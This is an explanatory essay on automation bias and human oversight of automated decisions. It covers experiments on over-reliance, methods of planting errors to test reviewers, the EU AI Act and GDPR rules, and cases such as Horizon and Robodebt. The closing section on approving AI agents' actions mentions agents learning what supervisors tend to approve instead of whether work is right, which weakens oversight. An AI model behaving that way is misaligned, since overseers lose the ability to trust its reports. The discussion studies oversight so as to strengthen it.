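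A list of the features that influenced an AI's estimate of a car's price describes how the AI reached its answer, but it doesn't help people much in finding out what the car is worth. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Tracing a path highlighted by the explanation takes much less effort than solving a large maze, and a wall across the path reveals an error. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, but not when the maze was easy. Tracing the path also confirms right answers, so this kind of explanation need not make people reject good advice.

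The insurance clerk described earlier had good reason to stop checking the better software, because a six-minute check cost £3.00 and saved only £1.60 on average. If the software highlighted the sentence that determined the code, and that cut the check to two minutes, the check would cost £1.00 and be worth making again. An explanation of a risk score can't help a judge check the score in this way, because nothing in the file shows whether the defendant will be rearrested.

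### Checking an AI that is usually right

People find it harder to check an AI's answers on subjects where the AI outperforms them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, using two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

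In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. The chatbot's answer was wrong on one of the four. Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers, because considering the alternative is a long-established way to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

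Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, still below the AI's 75 percent. Those who had read both arguments reached 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that read both arguments did clearly better on the questions that the AI got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on those it got right. A good remedy should have this effect, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and it rests on one question per person. Reading both arguments also made people less sure of answers that were usually right, so the probabilities they gave were less accurate.

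Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI was wrong, and 72 eventually got it right. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer, although the AI had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Looking for contradictions may stop working as AI improves, because a system can be wrong without contradicting itself.

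In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to other sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read the AI's answer and its reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of research online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up.

The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Both groups moved equally far towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, but the group with the list moved less when the answer was right. Legal, medical and Lojban experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

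In both groups, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims increased people's confidence in its conclusion. In one question, for example, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by a single word, but the list also included looking up the opening phrase. Confirming that phrase makes the AI seem reliable but doesn't help people choose, because the phrase was the same in both options.

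Ten other freelancers did the same research without AI and were also right 73 percent of the time on average. Their scores varied much more, from 50 to 90 percent, and the best two did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to establish that seeing the answers made good researchers less accurate, but scores varied less among those who saw them, which suggests that the answers brought both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy.

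### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first may never form their own opinion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to prevent this in a 2021 experiment. They asked 199 people to replace the meal ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

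These "cognitive forcing functions" reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A year later, Riccardo Fogliato and others tested the same idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Egocentric discounting, described earlier, is a likely reason. A general fall in agreement will do more harm than good for someone much less accurate than the AI, so answering first is most useful to people who are at least as accurate as it is.

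Answering before seeing the machine's advice doesn't remove automation bias. In the experiments on ear diseases and X-rays described earlier, clinicians answered before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. If the first answers are recorded, a hospital can also compare them with the AI's to learn how far the two sets of errors overlap.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two subtler ways to interrupt people. A "reflection machine" would prompt users to examine their reasons for a decision, and "defeaters" would show them reasons against the recommendation. Their paper is philosophical and doesn't test either. Defeaters resemble the arguments for both answers in the chatbot experiment, which is some reason to expect them to help when the AI is wrong.

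Another approach is to improve people's own judgement. In 2025 Buçinca and others reported an experiment in which an AI explained why its choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. Participants who received these explanations later did better on their own than those who received ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

### Displayed confidence

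A system can also display how likely it is to be right in each case. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias tends to be worse when users lack this information. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested such a display with instructor pilots who used a decision aid while flying a simulator in icy conditions. Pilots who saw continually updated information about how likely the aid was to be right stalled less often, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

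Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had less success in a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes. Showing the AI's confidence helped participants decide when to trust it but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that users also need knowledge that the AI lacks. In the invented example below, the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80, and the displayed confidence matches the aid's true accuracy.

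| Aid's displayed confidence | Cases | Aid right | Person right, if equally good at all cases | Person right, if the same cases are hard for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 64 | 68 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| All cases | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

A person who is equally good at all cases should follow the aid when it is 95 percent confident and trust their own answer otherwise. They will then be right in 76 + 16 = 92 cases, two more than the aid alone. If the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for the person, they will be right in only 76 + 12 = 88 cases with this policy, and would do better to always follow the aid.

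An aid that overstates its confidence can do harm. If it displays 95 percent confidence in cases where it is right only 75 percent of the time, even a sensible user will follow it when they should not.

### Warnings and practice with errors

Employers can tell people that a system makes mistakes or let them experience some. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a written warning on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

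| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Participants who had read that such systems make errors and that they must verify the ratings opened almost twice as many detailed pages for the first job. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly. Participants with basic instructions already made more than four out of five choices correctly, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. A warning that makes people more satisfied with their decisions without improving those decisions could still be harmful if it makes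 them less willing to accept correction.

People who opened more pages tended to choose better (the correlation between detailed pages opened and right choices was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). But more careful people may both read more and choose better, so this doesn't show that making everyone read more would help as much.

People seem to judge an aid's advice better after experiencing its errors than after being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that exposing people to an aid's failures during training made them check its diagnoses more thoroughly, although it did not prevent over-reliance completely. Examples can also teach trainees which cases an aid gets wrong, which they can't learn from being told that it is 90 percent reliable. But training can mislead people if the failures in it are much more common or more obvious than those at work.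 People may also learn to question alerts without learning to notice when an alert is missing, as with the students who trained as crews.

### Accountability

Making people answer for their decisions should help if they skip checks because mistakes have few consequences for them. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance in a simulated flight. Those accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, made fewer errors with the automated aid. Accountability for speed or for tracking the moving target did not have this benefit, so people seem to put their effort into what they will have to justify.

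The simulation was an unusually favourable test because the gauges were always right, so a student who checked them more could reject wrong directives without rejecting any right ones. At work, the evidence is often ambiguous. A decision-maker who faces an inquiry only after overruling the system also has a reason to follow it, as the doctor does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

The result was different for professional pilots. In the simulated flights with a false engine-fire warning, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The instruction may have had little effect because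 professional pilots already feel so responsible.

Kupfer and colleagues told their third group that data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. These participants reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions or choose better applicants.

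The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that it makes people think more carefully only if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves, and don't know which answer their audience prefers. An employee whose manager chose the software may find it easiest to justify agreeing with its recommendation.

Motivation can't improve a decision much when people don't know how to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Paying for accuracy had little effect in the research by Recchia and colleagues. The last 39 freelancers, who were offered $15 for every right answer, were 74 to 75 percent accurate, compared with 72 to 74 percent for the earlier ones.

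### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

To test whether any of these remedies works in practice, an employer needs to know which of the system's outputs are wrong. The employer can take cases with known answers, plant errors in some of them, mix them with ordinary work and count how many of the errors the reviewer catches. Someone must remove the planted errors before they affect a real decision. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

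A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70 percent, but luck has a large effect on such a small test. The 95 percent interval for the reviewer's true rate runs from roughly 48 to 85 percent, so the employer can't tell whether the reviewer misses about half of such errors or about one in seven. Planting more errors would narrow the range.

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
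|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 400 | 280 | 70% | 65–74% |

The share of errors a reviewer catches is informative only alongside the share of sound outputs they reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose one reviewer catches 70 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of sound outputs, and another catches 80 percent and rejects 30 percent. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, the second reviewer catches 16 errors instead of 14 but rejects 294 sound outputs instead of 49.

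The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, people caught 82 percent of the easy errors and 31 percent of the hard ones. At those rates, they would catch about 14 of 20 planted errors if 16 were easy and four were hard, but only about eight if 16 were hard and four were easy. An employer who plants mostly easy errors will overestimate how well reviewers catch hard ones.

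People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people looking for tools in images of cluttered objects missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore be much more alert than usual during a test in which every fifth output is wrong. The employer can avoid this by planting errors rarely over several months, but the result then takes longer to arrive.

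Planting errors in a system's output tests whether reviewers are checking it. It can also make them check more carefully if they are told which errors they missed, because a very accurate system gives them few other reminders. But reviewers who come to expect frequent errors may start to reject correct outputs, so an employer has to keep counting the errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject.

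The hardest errors to plant are those that both the person and the machine would miss, because whoever designs the test may not think of them either. The system's past failures are a good source of such errors. For instance, a breast-screening service could reuse old scans on which both the AI and the readers missed a cancer that doctors diagnosed later.

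## Whether a human reviewer is a real safeguard

An employer can plant errors to find out how many a reviewer catches, but laws on human oversight seldom require such a figure. They are mostly based on the assumption that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will notice when it goes wrong.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which uses it. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Under *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs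 for at least six months.

Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the duty on automation bias to the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and what happens after a mistake. They think Article 26 can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, although it does not mention automation bias. They also fear that providers will only add a notice to the instructions. In the experiment with student recruiters, such a warning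 made people open far more pages but did not clearly improve their choices.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation for this in its legislative history. A provider might therefore try to comply by making overseers more suspicious of everything the system recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to machine mistakes, to protect human autonomy. But untreated cancer harms a patient just as much when a doctor wrongly overrules the software as when the software misses the cancer.

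The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes, as Skitka's two-person crews apparently did when they watched the same display.

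### When the rules apply

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and criminal justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
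| Systems for public authorities that were in use before these dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems in use before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |

A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside these rules as long as its design stays much the same. The regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for AI in products if other safety laws protect people at least as well. It weakened a separate duty on staff training, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

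Some systems will escape the high-risk rules because their provider decides that they pose no significant risk, and no authority checks that decision before the system goes on sale. A provider can decide this, for example, because the system isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can affect that review too.

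### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has consented to.

A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the law is unclear about how much the employee must contribute, and that an outsider can hardly prove whether the employee really made the decision.

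The Court of Justice of the European Union made this kind of avoidance harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this can apply even if the lender's employee has real power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

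A reviewer's decision can match the score even if the reviewer did not rely on it heavily. In the Wisconsin trial, judges made the recommended decision almost as often when they could not see the recommendation as when they could. A court that knew only how often the judges agreed with the recommendation would greatly overestimate its influence.

The ruling also covers lenders who use a score well. If a score is much more accurate than the lender's staff, a well-informed employee will follow it almost every time, and so will draw strongly on it. Article 22 allows such decisions where a contract or consent permits them, but the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. People need these rights even when a score is very accurate, because it will still be wrong about some of them.

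### What a human reviewer can add

The best argument for human review is that people have information the system lacks. The screeners at the child-abuse hotline had heard the allegations, and the better bail judges used facts that the formula left out. The argument is much weaker when reviewers see only the system's own data.

Review can also give the affected person someone to persuade. A reviewer who hears complaints learns new facts and sees a higher proportion of mistakes than one who monitors every output. Suppose a system refuses a benefit to 100 people, five of them wrongly. If four of those five complain, and ten of the other 95 do, then four of the 14 complaints are justified, or 29 percent, compared with 5 percent of all refusals that were wrong. This works only if people know about the system and have the means to complain. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when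 a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

The third argument is that someone should be responsible for a decision that changes a person's life. But it is unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had no real chance to catch. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar warning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It thinks that if an operator misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system let alerts pile up and why the procedures gave too little guidance, rather than why the operator failed to stop the problem.

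### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An official who faces criticism of an algorithm can answer that a person makes the final decision.

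An invented example shows how the first flaw leads to the second. A benefits office makes mistakes in 6 percent of cases. It is considering software that makes mistakes in 10 percent, but it expects reviewers to catch 70 percent of those mistakes.

| Share of the software's errors that reviewers catch | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 70%, as the office expects | 3% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 8% |

If reviewers catch only 20 percent, a change that promised to halve the number of mistakes increases it by a third. The office would not have bought the software without its belief in the reviewers. (The table assumes that reviewers never overturn a right decision. If they do, the software has to be better still.)

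Green proposes that governments stop assuming human oversight works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight is effective. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

His claim about people's abilities is too broad if it means that reviewers never help, since the hotline staff did resist wrong scores. But it is a good reason to require the agency to show that its reviewers help. Whether they do depends on what they know and how their errors overlap with the system's, and the agency can test both before it relies on them.

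### Proving bias in a single decision

Someone harmed by an agency's decision may want to prove that the reviewer simply deferred to the system. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this is difficult because psychologists establish bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, while a court normally has to judge one decision or a few.

The Madrid experiment with family doctors shows how hard it can be to prove that an AI caused a doctor's mistake. Among doctors who saw a wrong suggestion, 57 percent made the same wrong diagnosis, but so did 40 percent of those who didn't see it. If we take these figures at face value and assume the suggestion never steered anyone away from the wrong diagnosis, it caused 17 of every 57 matching errors, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 30 percent. A patient who had to show that the AI probably caused the mistake would fail, even with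 a controlled experiment as evidence. Even if the AI did cause the mistake, the doctor may have been reasonable to follow its suggestion.

Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider treats it as a sign of unfairness if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. If four of ten men and three of ten women get an interview, the ratio is 75 percent. The employer may still consider the process fair, and inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court would have to decide what a fair shortlist was before it could say that the person who approved this one was biased.

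Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, including the time stamps of decisions. Time stamps can be good evidence of neglect, because a reviewer who approved a 30-page file after four seconds did not read it, even if the decision was right. But a reviewer could also keep the file open for ten minutes without reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement would be the most thorough option, but they doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost.

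### Deference built into procedures

An institution can defer to a computer even if many of the people in it have doubts. The British Post Office introduced Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in 1999. The system showed shortfalls at many branches where no money was missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software had caused shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned many of the convictions.

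The subpostmasters knew what had happened in their own branches, which is the kind of knowledge human oversight depends on. But more scepticism would not have helped them, because they could not examine the underlying data or record in Horizon that they disputed a figure. They could phone a helpline, but often remained responsible for the money afterwards.

English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. Subpostmasters without access to Fujitsu's error records could hardly produce such evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

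Most computers are right nearly all the time, but they can be wrong far more often in the cases that reach a court. Suppose accounting software is right about 9,990 of 10,000 branch accounts and shows a false shortfall in the other ten. If money is really missing from ten other branches, the software reports 20 shortfalls, and half of them are false. A court that presumes each report is correct because the software is 99.9 percent accurate will be wrong about half of them.

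Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and sent them debt notices when the two did not match. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have had an income while claiming to have none, and to owe the government money. Recipients had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt.

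Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. A conscientious employee who checked only the arithmetic would also have missed the mistake, which was in the rule. Reviewers who work through one case at a time are poorly placed to notice such a mistake or correct it for everyone else.

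### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sarah Sterz and others (2024). The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information needed to evaluate the system's output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions apply to the organisation as much as to the reviewer. The subpostmasters had neither a way to intervene nor the information they needed, and Robodebt's targets undermined the intentions that the role required.

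Poland's employment service is an example of the third. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result, as Article 26 will require, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

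The fourth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because employees can share their employer's bad priorities. The EDPS describes a study by the Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that had been made fairer, and others from an AI without this correction. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. If the system and its reviewer both favour the company, the review cannot correct that bias.

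These conditions are necessary, but an organisation could meet all four and still have reviewers who can't recognise the system's mistakes. The EDPS therefore recommends regular outside audits. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect justified trust. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often officers reached the same conclusion without the system, and what happened in cases where they disagreed with it.

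### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, bring the same problem to everyday work. An agent that writes software may require a programmer to approve each command before it runs. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) argues that someone can meet this requirement without understanding anything about the command, and that programmers often have no realistic way to assess the consequences in the time they have.

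A high approval rate alone does not show that this is happening. In the invented example below, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do harm.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 15 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 97.5% |
| Rejects 25 actions at random | 0.5 on average | 24.5 on average | 97.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

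The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one stops three-quarters of the harmful actions and the other almost none. From the approval rate alone, an employer can work out only the maximum number of harmful actions a reviewer could have stopped. Someone who approves 99.5 percent of the 1,000 actions has rejected five, so they have stopped at most a quarter of the harmful ones. To find out how many they did stop, the employer needs to know which actions were harmful, which again means planting some or investigating afterwards.

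Approving without much thought can also be reasonable. If the programmer can undo a change to a file in seconds, checking it beforehand may take more effort than it is worth. Deleting a customer database, however, may be impossible to undo. A system that asks for approval of both in the same way trains people to approve even the dangerous requests without checking, because nearly all the others were harmless.

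Lumbroso proposes that agents record, for every important choice, what would have made them choose differently. If an agent combining two versions of a program reports only that it kept the newer one, the programmer can do little except trust it. If it adds that the older version still refers to a part of the program that no longer exists, the programmer can look for that reference, which can expose a false reason. Such a record resembles the maze explanations described earlier, which helped because people could check them easily.

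Lumbroso thinks such records matter even more when agents supervise other agents. Each agent may learn what its supervisor tends to approve rather than whether the work is right, and a person at the top who receives only approvals cannot tell the difference. A recorded reason can pass up the chain intact, and anyone with the right knowledge can test it. The evidence for the proposal is thin so far, consisting mainly of Lumbroso's own projects, which he presents as illustrations, with no comparison to the same work done without such records.
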